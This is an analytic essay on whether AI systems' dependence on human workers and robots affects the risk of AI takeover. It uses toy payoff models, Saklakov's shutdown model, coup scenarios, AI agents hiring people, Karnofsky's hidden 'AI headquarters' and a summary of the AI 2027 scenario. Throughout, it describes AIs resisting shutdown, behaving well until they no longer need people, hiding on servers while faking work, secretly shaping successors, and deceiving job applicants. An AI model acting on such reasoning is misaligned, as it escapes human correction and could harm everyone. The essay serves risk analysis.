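- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds;
- *s* is the share of its capacity that the AI could keep without people;
- *U* is the value of success at full capacity, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there;
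- *c* is the cost of failure;
- *b* is the value of continuing to cooperate.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *U* is 10, *c* is 2 and *b* is 4. The left-hand side is then 6*s* − 0.8, which exceeds 4 only if *s* is above 0.8. So an AI that would lose more than a fifth of its capacity without people would do better by cooperating.

Robots raise *s* by taking over repairs, but they may also raise *p*, for example by guarding a building or keeping the power on during a strike. As the chance of success rises, the AI can tolerate losing more of its capacity.

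| Chance of success (*p*) | An attack pays if *s* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 (so it never pays) |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |

An AI with a 90% chance of winning would therefore attack even if it expected to lose half its capacity, so people can't judge their safety only by how much of the maintenance robots do. Robots that did half the maintenance and were strong enough to hold the site could be more dangerous than very weak robots that did three-quarters of it.

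Robots might also reduce *c*, the AI's loss from a failed attempt, if they let it keep going somewhere else. With *c* at zero and *p* at 0.6, the threshold for *s* falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Making cooperation more attractive raises the threshold. If *b* rises from 4 to 5, the threshold goes from 0.80 to 0.97, and if *b* is above 5.2, even an AI that needs nobody does better by cooperating.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law people and AIs are probably heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, even though both would lose a lot in the fight. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, as companies can. This could raise *b*, because an AI with property and valuable contracts would have more to lose. But property is also a source of power, and an AI that could legally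 buy robots and power stations might become self-sufficient sooner.

### How patience and the threat of shutdown affect the choice

The toy model leaves out time, which is central to Saklakov's (2026) *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI receives a fixed reward at every step, and people may shut it down at any step. The AI can take a one-time penalty to seize control, after which nobody can ever shut it down. He assumes the attempt always succeeds.

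Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% at each step and the AI values the next step's reward at 99% of the present one. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward. Seizing control is worth 99, minus what the AI would lose in the fight, so the AI is better off seizing control unless it would lose more than about 49. An AI that valued the next step's reward at only 90% of the present one would get 9.2 from cooperating and 9 from seizing control, so it wouldn't fight even if it would lose nothing by fighting.

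Saklakov doesn't include dependence on people, but it is easy to add. If the far-sighted AI kept only half its reward after a takeover, taking over would be worth 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. On these numbers, needing people for half its capacity would deter it.

In the model, threatening an AI with shutdown can also backfire. If the risk of shutdown rises from 1% to 5% per step, cooperating is worth only about 17, and the AI would accept losing up to 82 in a fight. The threat backfires because good behaviour doesn't reduce the risk. Shutdown works as a deterrent when people use it only in response to bad behaviour. In practice, companies retire even well-behaved AIs when better ones arrive, and a misaligned AI might see that as a risk it could escape only by fighting.

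Saklakov proves that peace can't be stable if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because people who understood this would try to shut it down first. The proof assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. This is unrealistic because people could easily miss the danger or see one that isn't there. He also relies on earlier work showing that most possible goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can't infer much from this about how likely any particular model is to resist.

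### Why the number of people matters before it reaches zero

In a discussion with Lee, Cotra said it matters whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only hundreds or thousands, she argued, a few "coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for an AI to take over. People as a whole could then lose their leverage well before robots could do every job.

The arithmetic supports her if the AI can use almost anyone. With a world population of about eight billion, it would need the following share of people to cooperate:

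| People needed | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |

An AI that needed one person in every 400 to cooperate would need something like a mass movement. If it needed only one in eight million, it could recruit them with money, threats or persuasion.

The situation is very different if the AI needs particular people. Suppose it relies on 1,000 specialists, none of whom it can replace, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing to work. The chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. With 100 specialists it is 37%, and with ten it is 90%. A real workforce would have some slack, so one refusal wouldn't stop all the work, but a small group of experts can have more leverage than a large group of labourers.

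Cotra raised this distinction herself when she asked how far the remaining people would need their own expertise and how far an AI could simply direct them. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through willing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it. If an AI supplied the expertise, its workers would become interchangeable, even if their number stayed the same.

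Skilled workers may be harder to coerce. In *Silicon leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that an AI that took control by force would lose the unwritten knowledge that keeps chip factories productive, because surveillance cannot capture why an expert senses a problem with a production run. On this view, even a superintelligent AI would depend on willing experts for at least a decade.

Fear can produce skilled work, at least when someone can check the result. The Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers design aircraft, and Andrei Tupolev's team developed a successful bomber that way. Checking the work would be harder in a chip factory, where results come slowly and a worker could pass off sabotage as an ordinary fault. An AI that coerced chip workers would therefore probably get fewer and worse chips, but it would still get some.

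Lee doubts that thousands of people could be enough, because the remaining jobs would be so widely scattered. If he is right, an AI trying to keep growing is a long way from Cotra's threshold. An AI trying only to keep one well-stocked site running for a few years would need far fewer people and might reach the threshold much sooner.

### Would dependence keep people free, or only alive?

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to control them. Plantation owners in the Americas depended almost completely on the people they enslaved, and used guards, laws and violence to control them. In the toy model, an AI that killed everyone might keep 10% of its capacity, while one that forced people to keep working might keep 85%. With the original numbers, killing everyone would be a bad choice for the AI, but enslaving people would be worth 4.3, slightly more than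 the 4 it gets from cooperating.

Thompson's models are about what happens next. He assumes a misaligned superintelligence that is stronger than people and wants what they produce, and considers three situations, each worse for people than the one before:

- **People can leave.** Rival AIs compete for people's output, so an AI that takes too much loses its workers to the others.
- **People can't leave.** A single AI rules everyone. If it is patient, it takes some of what they make and leaves the rest, because ruined people would produce less for it later.
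- **The AI has no long-term stake in people.** They can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, leaving it nothing to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance.

Thompson bases the last case on research into banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose penalties and have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

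That usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, misaligned AI must mean extinction. However, all three situations assume that people produce something the AI can't get elsewhere with fewer resources. Suppose people make 100 units of goods a year and would stop if the AI took everything. If it took 40 a year instead, it would have 120 after three years, more than the 100 it could take once. If robots could make the same goods without people, the AI would lose little by taking everything, including the land and electricity that people use. Being useful might keep people alive under an AI that ruled them, but maintenance robots would weaken that protection as well.

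In Saklakov's model, a patient AI has more reason to seize power to escape the risk of shutdown. Thompson's model covers the stage after an AI has taken control, when patience gives it more reason to look after a productive population. The same AI could therefore be more likely to seize power and less likely to kill people afterwards, for as long as it needed them.

An AI could also cooperate until it no longer needed people, then attack. In the meantime it could help design robots and improve its own repair systems, and every step would look like good work. Years of good behaviour from an AI that depends on people are therefore weak evidence about what it would do once it didn't.

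Waiting is risky for an AI, however. If it faces a 1% chance of being retired or retrained each month, it has about a 55% chance of lasting five years and a 30% chance of lasting ten. Current models are usually replaced much faster than that. An AI that planned to wait would have to count on later models sharing its goals, or get a copy of itself out of its developers' reach.

Cotra suggests that a near-term model trying to take over would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. Watching would work best if the AI had to build factories in secret. It would be much less useful if companies were already building automated factories as fast as they could, since the AI would only need to let them continue.

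### Who could refuse an order?

Dependence also limits what people can do to each other. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with robot soldiers might never face such a refusal.

Forethought's report on coups observes that "even dictators rely on others". They need soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and each group can refuse. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which pass every test and act on that loyalty later. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computer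 systems.

In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their software requires them to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders when the two conflict. A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

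Maintenance robots would matter more after a coup. Today, workers who shut down power stations, ports and railways can make a country ungovernable even if the army backs the new ruler. Forethought warns that strikes might stop working if AI systems could replace the strikers. The ruler could eventually replace loyal supporters too, and would then not have to keep anyone happy. Robots that can only repair equipment would weaken workers' power to block a ruler, but soldiers could still refuse to cooperate.

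A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and would have few people to help control it. A coup by a person could therefore make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI handed power back to the plotter, that would suggest its developers had succeeded in making it obedient, but its obedience would not protect anyone else.

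A commenter in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who thinks rule by a small group would be only a tenth as bad as rule by an AI should check how each safeguard affects both risks. Audits for hidden loyalties would help with both. But a safeguard that stopped a few people from directing the machines could make things worse if it also made the machines harder to stop.

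People could also lose this leverage without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". In Jedlička's summary of their argument (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI replaces people at work, then makes more of the culture they consume and runs more of the state, until institutions no longer serve them. This extends Binder's worry about governments that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers.

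Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, is sceptical. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would still own the machines after wages disappeared, so the income would go to people. Because few people own much, he expects power to become very concentrated. But he sees no good reason why the politicians and executives at the top would lose control too, unless the AI was misaligned. They would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

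Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Still, British monarchs lost that power through civil war, revolution and struggles with Parliament, so their history is poor evidence that rulers lose control without noticing. Davidson's argument is fairly strong for the people at the top, but his conclusion for everyone else is almost as bleak as the one he criticises.

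Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, as though people would lose power without resisting. He argues that the most serious disruption could come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect robots to replace them have a reason to strike while their employers still need them. American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 in a dispute over pay and automation, and their new contract restricts automation.

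Binder doubts that resistance in one place could stop automation for long. He argues that if one American state kept robots out, companies would build their factories in neighbouring states that allowed robots, and those states would collect the profits. He is probably right about data centres and ordinary factories. His argument is less convincing for advanced chips, because no other company could quickly replace TSMC's plants if the engineers who repair their machines went on strike.

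## Could an AI take power without robots?

If an AI could get what it wanted through people, or through a technology that doesn't need robots, limits on robots would achieve much less. Some kinds of power clearly don't require robots. Someone with a bank account and an internet connection can rent buildings, pay staff and trade shares without leaving home, and a capable AI could do the same. It is less clear how far an AI could get this way before it needed workers who couldn't refuse.

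### AI agents already hire people

The simplest way for an AI to act in the physical world is to pay somebody. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents can post jobs, choose workers and pay them. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

Far fewer people seem to get work there. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied the 303 jobs on the site's public list on one day that February. At least 99 had arrived through channels meant for software, though people may have been behind some of them. The typical job paid $25, and workers could do more than nine in ten remotely. Only 37 were marked completed, and 35 of those had no record of a hire.

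Some of the jobs AI agents offered were strange. One agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell because, it said, "I need a body". Another, quoted in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), wanted someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. A WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, although one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours about delivering flowers. In March 2026 a man released a lobster into the sea for a bot, but Futurism's *Liberation Day* notes that people were helping to run the bot, and the man complained that he hadn't been paid.

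Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses to see what goes wrong, has tried having an AI employ people for longer periods. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer (Fortune, 2026). Luna didn't tell some applicants it was an AI when it expected this to put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

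In August 2026 Luna, an AI managing a San Francisco store, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

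The agent running Andon's café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

These cases show that AI agents can recruit people and give them orders, at least when a company provides the money and the legal identity. The agents were poor managers, but better models will probably make fewer such mistakes, so we shouldn't rely on their incompetence. Someone who only followed instructions might have put the eggs in the oven, so it also helps to have workers who understand their jobs.

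### What would people do for an AI?

An AI could get help by paying people, deceiving them, threatening them or winning them over. Payment and deception work best for short, separate tasks. Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each specialist only their own part of the plan. A courier who delivers one parcel may not know what it is for. RentAHuman makes this easier, since it labelled 300 of the 303 employers in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample as human, including all those that used the software channels.

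An AI might not even have to hire anyone. A reader commenting on Understanding AI suggested that an AI controlling an Amazon warehouse's software could send goods to any address while the staff packed boxes as usual. It could do this until somebody noticed, which might take a while if it diverted only a few parcels but probably not if it was supplying a weapons programme.

Threats work at a distance too, but they are risky for the AI because any victim who goes to the police could expose the whole scheme.

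In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), Lee argues that long-term loyalty would be the hardest thing for an AI to get. It would need people to work for it for months or years and keep this secret from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers and find in-person conversations more persuasive than emails, but an AI has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person.

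That argument looks weaker now that many people talk to chatbots every day. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied "That's very wise". He was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill, and the plan was his own. His case shows that a chatbot can strengthen someone's intentions, which is much easier than getting thousands of people to do skilled work in secret.

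### A thousand people or tens of millions?

An AI without robots would probably need a very large number of workers, even if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She also raised the possibility that a thousand unskilled people directed this way could keep an AI population going, but she meant that they would work alongside millions of robots, doing the odd jobs left over.

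Lee doubts that a thousand would be enough even with the robots, partly because the remaining jobs would be so scattered. He also argues that if an AI needed so few bodies, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Good instructions would reduce the number of people an AI needs, but not by enough. If it would otherwise need 20 million people and its advice made each of them two or three times as productive, it would still need about 7 to 10 million.

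Lee's hope that people would refuse to take orders from an AI may not matter much. Most of the millions of people the AI would need already work for power companies, mines and chip factories, so they wouldn't have to join a conspiracy. An AI that had taken power would only need them to keep turning up for work. Most railway and power workers in occupied Europe did so during the Second World War. But they had families to feed and soldiers watching them, and an AI without robots would have to find people to act as its soldiers.

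An AI might be able to seize power with a small number of committed helpers, as long as millions of other people carried on as normal. Keeping power would be much harder if those people stopped work.

### Could tiny machines replace robots?

An AI might also make robots unnecessary by developing small, partly biological machines, an idea Cotra raised with Lee. Cotra suggests AI software might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that would use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

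Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a superintelligence could take power without robots very quickly. In a scenario from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to combine them. This produces a crude microscopic factory, which builds more capable machines.

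Such machines could multiply far faster than robots. One gram of material that doubled every three hours would become a million tonnes in about five days if it never ran short of energy or nutrients. In practice it would run short of both. The microbes also couldn't do work such as repairing a power station unless somebody had worked out how to make them do it.

Lee doubts that an AI could secretly build microscopic robots that assemble objects atom by atom. The idea goes back to a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. A major scientific review in 2006 found that its feasibility "cannot be reliably predicted", and Lee, writing in 2023, saw no meaningful progress since then. The best nanoscale technology people have is the computer chip, and chip factories cost billions of dollars.

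Evolution provides another reason for doubt. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that it would be very hard to find a strategy that living things hadn't already tried. Another replied that machine guns would have helped large animals, yet none evolved them. That is a good answer, because evolution can't easily reach designs that are useless until complete. But people needed mines and factories to make machine guns, which rather supports Lee's argument.

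The disagreement is mostly about how far intelligence can replace experiment. Suppose a project needs 200 rounds of laboratory work, each taking two weeks and depending on the last. The project would take nearly eight years even if the AI thought instantly. If better predictions cut the rounds to 20, it would take 40 weeks. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need very few rounds, while Lee expects it to need many, along with large laboratories and many skilled people.

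DeepMind's AlphaFold offers some support to both sides. It can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, a job that used to take months or years in a laboratory. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment, and nobody has a similar record of working self-copying machines. Biologists do have a lot of data on living cells, which makes Cotra's partly biological version more plausible than Drexler's. Even so, an AI would be very unlikely to get a new kind of organism to do industrial work without years of testing.

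If this route did work, limits on robots would do little to stop it. A laboratory needs only a few skilled people, who might believe they were doing ordinary research.

An engineered virus would be a simpler weapon, and Lee accepts that an AI might trick someone into making one. But the AI would still need robots to do the maintenance work of the people the virus killed.

### Could AIs win by outnumbering people?

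Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AIs have turned against people and asks whether they could win. His answer starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it.

Using estimates by Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power used for training could run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, and that many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and grow to billions.

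The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computing power used to train the AI and the computing power needed to run it. If training took a thousand times less computing power and running each copy took as much as before, there would be 300,000 copies, which is the size of a large company's workforce and much less alarming.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would first acquire an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers safely. They might recruit people to buy it for them, using bribes, threats or a promise of better treatment after the AIs won. Or they might hide on a company's own servers and fake the work they were supposed to do. Until they were ready, most of them would behave well. Eventually the headquarters would have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they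 hesitate to attack many small countries.

Lee replied to this essay in the comments on his own article. He asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers would build an army.

- **A large factory** needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory is for. The workers will probably realise they are making killer robots, and some of them will report it.
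- **A remote island** has no officials, but it also has no port or airport. Building those might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.
- **Small secret workshops** around the world could make a lot of small arms, but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war.

Lee makes a related point about the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, but building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars. When it was ready, President Truman decided how to use it.

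Lee's reply works well against an AI that has to build an army from nothing. It also exposes a gap in Karnofsky's argument, because his AIs start without bodies but their headquarters has factories and manufacturing robots to make military equipment. Karnofsky gives good reasons to think that AIs could begin a takeover without robots, but much weaker ones to think they could finish it without them.

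Lee's reply is less convincing if the AI can work through a government. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might make a deal with one or threaten its leaders. A government can issue its own permits and already has an army. The Manhattan Project also counts against Lee, because most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. That secrecy depended on the powers of a state at war, and Soviet spies found out anyway.

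The most plausible takeover without robots would look a lot like a human coup, with an AI advising or controlling the people at the top. Soldiers and officials could still refuse to cooperate.

Lee's argument will also get weaker as robots spread. An official who would question the first fully automated factory may not question the thousandth. Lee himself says a takeover might become more plausible once robots do a large share of physical work, though he expects that to take decades. Cotra goes further, writing that it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over once they ran every country's industry and armed forces.

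### What would robots add?

For now, people would be better helpers for an AI than robots in most ways. An AI can hire a courier within hours, while a humanoid is expensive and may not be able to climb stairs. People are also less conspicuous. A man in a high-visibility jacket outside a substation would attract far less attention than a humanoid.

If robots became common and dependable, they could work faster and more reliably than people, partly because new skills spread faster through software than through training. Robots could also make a large operation easier to hide because, unlike human workers, they don't question what they are building or talk to journalists. Their owners could still inspect their logs, unless the AI controlled those too.

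The biggest difference between human workers and robots under an AI's control is that the robots wouldn't refuse its orders. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people in Ukraine by breaking into the computers that ran part of the grid. Lee notes that utility workers restored the power within hours by bypassing the computers. If robots had replaced those workers and the attacker controlled the robots, there might have been nobody to restore the power.

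How much robots matter depends on what the AI is trying to achieve.

| Outcome | Does the AI need robots? | What else could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over markets, elections or governments | No | Money, persuasion and access to computers |
| Domination while people go along with it | Probably not | Allies who control a government, and workers who keep turning up |
| Domination when people refuse to work or fight | Probably | Human enforcers who stay loyal, or a new technology |
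| Human extinction that the AI survives | Almost certainly | Self-copying machines that can maintain its hardware |
| Human extinction that also ends the AI | No | A sufficiently deadly weapon |

Limits on robots would therefore be most useful for preventing an AI from ruling people who refused to cooperate, or from surviving without people. They would do very little to stop it from influencing people, and it could use that influence to get the limits removed. It might persuade ministers that a rival country was pulling ahead in automation, or help a friendly company win an exemption, and so get people to build the robots it needed.

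## How could control be lost once an AI runs the robots?

A company that hands all its maintenance to an AI can take it back a year later if it still has technicians, tools and a way to switch the AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes a permanent loss of control only when people have no realistic way left to undo it. They add that each step in a scenario needs its own evidence. For example, a robot ignoring a stop command is little evidence of whether someone could cut its power.

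People could lose control in at least five ways. The AI could end up controlling the means of shutting it down. Skilled technicians could disappear. One fault could reach every robot at once. A misaligned AI could openly build up an industry and then attack. Someone could turn working robots into weapons. Only the open build-up requires an AI with bad goals.

### Shutdown stops working

Suppose an AI manages a data centre and directs its repair robots. The robots have to get through doors, so the AI also controls the locks. It saves electricity by moving jobs between servers, so it controls some of the power switches too. The staff's emergency plan is to send a shutdown command and, if that fails, to send someone inside.

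Both parts of that plan now depend on the AI. It could ignore the command, keep the door locked, or have a robot reconnect whatever a technician unplugs. It might do this to protect itself, or only because its owner told it to keep strangers out.

Facebook had a milder version of this problem in October 2021, without a rogue AI. According to Facebook (2021), a routine command meant to measure spare capacity on the network linking its data centres disconnected them all. A bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Engineers then lost their normal remote access, their backup access and many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook sent people to the sites, but it had designed the buildings to keep intruders out and the equipment to resist tampering, so getting in and making changes took extra time.

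The property news site Bisnow reports that the outage also affected the keycard system, and quotes a Facebook insider as saying that the people who could get into the buildings didn't know what to do there. The outage lasted from about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time until that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

Several of Facebook's seemingly separate ways in relied on the same network. If a site has three ways to shut down an AI and each fails one time in ten, all three will fail together only one time in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. If all three run through one system, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. An AI that controls the network, the locks and the robots would be such a system, and unlike a software bug, it could respond to attempts to bypass it.

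Facebook's engineers did get in, though, and fixed the problem the same day. Nothing was trying to stop them, and people still knew how the equipment worked.

People could no longer easily regain control once the AI's machines could restore power faster than anyone outside its control could cut it. Most data centres are far from this point because the grid operator can disconnect them from outside. A site with its own gas plant is harder to cut off, especially if robots run the plant. An AI that works from many sites could also survive losing one, so the danger is greatest if companies build all their sites this way.

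Robots could also make stopping an AI more harmful to people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It places disabling robots in the middle of three levels of response. The most drastic level includes shutting down power supplies, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. If robots were guarding the data centres, governments might have to choose between cutting the power and leaving the AI running.

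Control would not be lost this way if people could cut the power without relying on the AI and someone was willing to do so in time, or if the AI accepted being shut down.

### The technicians disappear

A company can stop hiring technicians once robots are cheaper and reliable enough, even if it doesn't completely trust the AI that runs them. At first, the remaining technicians supervise the robots and handle the difficult repairs. As they retire, nobody replaces them, and colleges close courses that no longer lead to jobs. Manufacturers then redesign their equipment for robots, and new server halls leave no room for a person to work. Each decision saves money, so control can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

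*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this "erosion of control". It describes a stage at which people can't separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, and no longer have the skills to take over. That is a prediction, but fading skills have already caused trouble in other industries.

**Aviation.** In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the controls and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, though lack of practice wasn't the only cause. Stephen Casner and colleagues later tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed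 instruments.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation gives plant operators less practice, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill. When ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company could keep some plants running by hand because its workers still knew how.

The Ukrainian crews who restored electricity after the 2015 cyberattack had manual switches and knew how to use them. Without the switches or that knowledge, the power would probably have stayed off for longer.

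The pilots' results suggest that the ability to diagnose problems may fade before manual skill does. This matters for data centres if Meta prefers "smart hands" to people who can troubleshoot, because a site could end up with plenty of staff who can change a pump but can't work out which one needs changing.

If a company with 10,000 technicians stopped hiring and lost 10% of those remaining each year, it would have about 3,500 after ten years and about 1,200 after 20. If each of those 1,200 could train two newcomers a year, and the newcomers could then teach others, the company would have more than 10,000 again in two years. But cooling equipment might last only weeks or months without maintenance, so much of the site could be offline before enough people had finished training.

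Control becomes hard to take back once retraining people to do the maintenance would take longer than the equipment can run without it, and the resulting outage would do more harm than people are willing to accept. This would happen sooner if everyone with the relevant experience had left. In the 2000s the US government needed more Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took years of work and tens of millions of dollars.

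Robots might preserve knowledge better than Fogbank's makers did, since they can record every repair on video. A well-aligned AI could also teach new technicians. Losing human technicians would then be inconvenient rather than disastrous, though the company that owned the AI would have a lot of leverage over its customers. The worst case is that people need to replace an AI that has failed or that won't help them replace it.

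Economic statistics might not reveal the problem. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which people stay rich and GDP keeps growing while they make fewer and fewer of the economic decisions. Jedlička objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious robot failure or a bankrupt supplier could persuade companies to keep their technicians. Insurers could do the same by charging more to cover sites that nobody knew how to repair. But these pressures could prevent this loss of control only if they came while companies still had technicians.

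### One fault reaches every robot

If a fleet of robots shares one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once, whereas human technicians make different mistakes at different times. The fault could be a bad update, a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, or an intruder's instructions. Control could be lost this way if the robots share a model that can be updated remotely and there are too few people to do their work.

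The closest precedent for a bad update is probably the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The security company sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so someone had to fix each one in person.

If robots had been responsible for fixing those computers and had the same fault, people would have had to fix the robots first. Suppose a faulty update disables a million robots and each needs half an hour of a technician's time. With 10,000 technicians working eight hours a day, the repairs take about six days. If only 1,000 technicians remain, they take two months, which is about as long as some cooling systems might run without maintenance.

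Even a very reliable update process can eventually cause this kind of failure. If a company updates its fleet every week and one update in 1,000 disables all the robots, the chance of such a failure is about 5% in any year and 40% over ten years. Testing each update on a few robots first would catch most bad ones, but it would miss a fault that appears only on a certain date or in a heatwave.

An intruder could do more harm than a bad update because the robots would keep working. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from acting for an AI-enabled adversary. In one example, hijacked vehicles, drones and robots are used to attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, disrupting a third of America's container shipping capacity. They point out that people able to repair the damage might be scarce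 if robots had taken over that work. They also think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings and that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce those risks.

Robot operators may have few different models to spread the risk across. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five leading companies, each running huge numbers of copies of up to three top models, so that about ten "minds" would make almost all the decisions. A fleet that used several models would be less likely to stop all at once, but it would also give intruders more ways in.

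Separate AI systems can also fail together if they react to each other, even if none of them has that result as a goal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls this a "cascade event" and compares it to a flash crash, in which trading programs drive prices down before anyone can step in.

Most shared faults would be reversible. Facebook's engineers had practised for large failures, which helped them bring services back gradually. A sudden return could have damaged electrical systems, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Recovery becomes much harder if the robots break equipment that is slow to replace, such as large power transformers, which can take two years or more to arrive. A fault also becomes a lasting loss of control if an intruder or a misaligned model keeps control of the robots and uses them to resist repair.

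### An AI builds up an industry, then turns on people

The best-known account of an AI using robots to take over is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the version that ends in disaster, governments and companies want nearly all the factories and robots that the AI builds. It happens in four stages:

1. In late 2027 a leading American company sees signs that its AI, Agent-4, may be misaligned. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust with good advice and skilful lobbying.
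2. In 2028 America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive regulations. Agent-5 instructs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month.
3. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one that is supposed to serve both. In fact, it serves the two misaligned AIs, which had made their own deal.
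4. In 2030 the robot economy needs the land people live on. The new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

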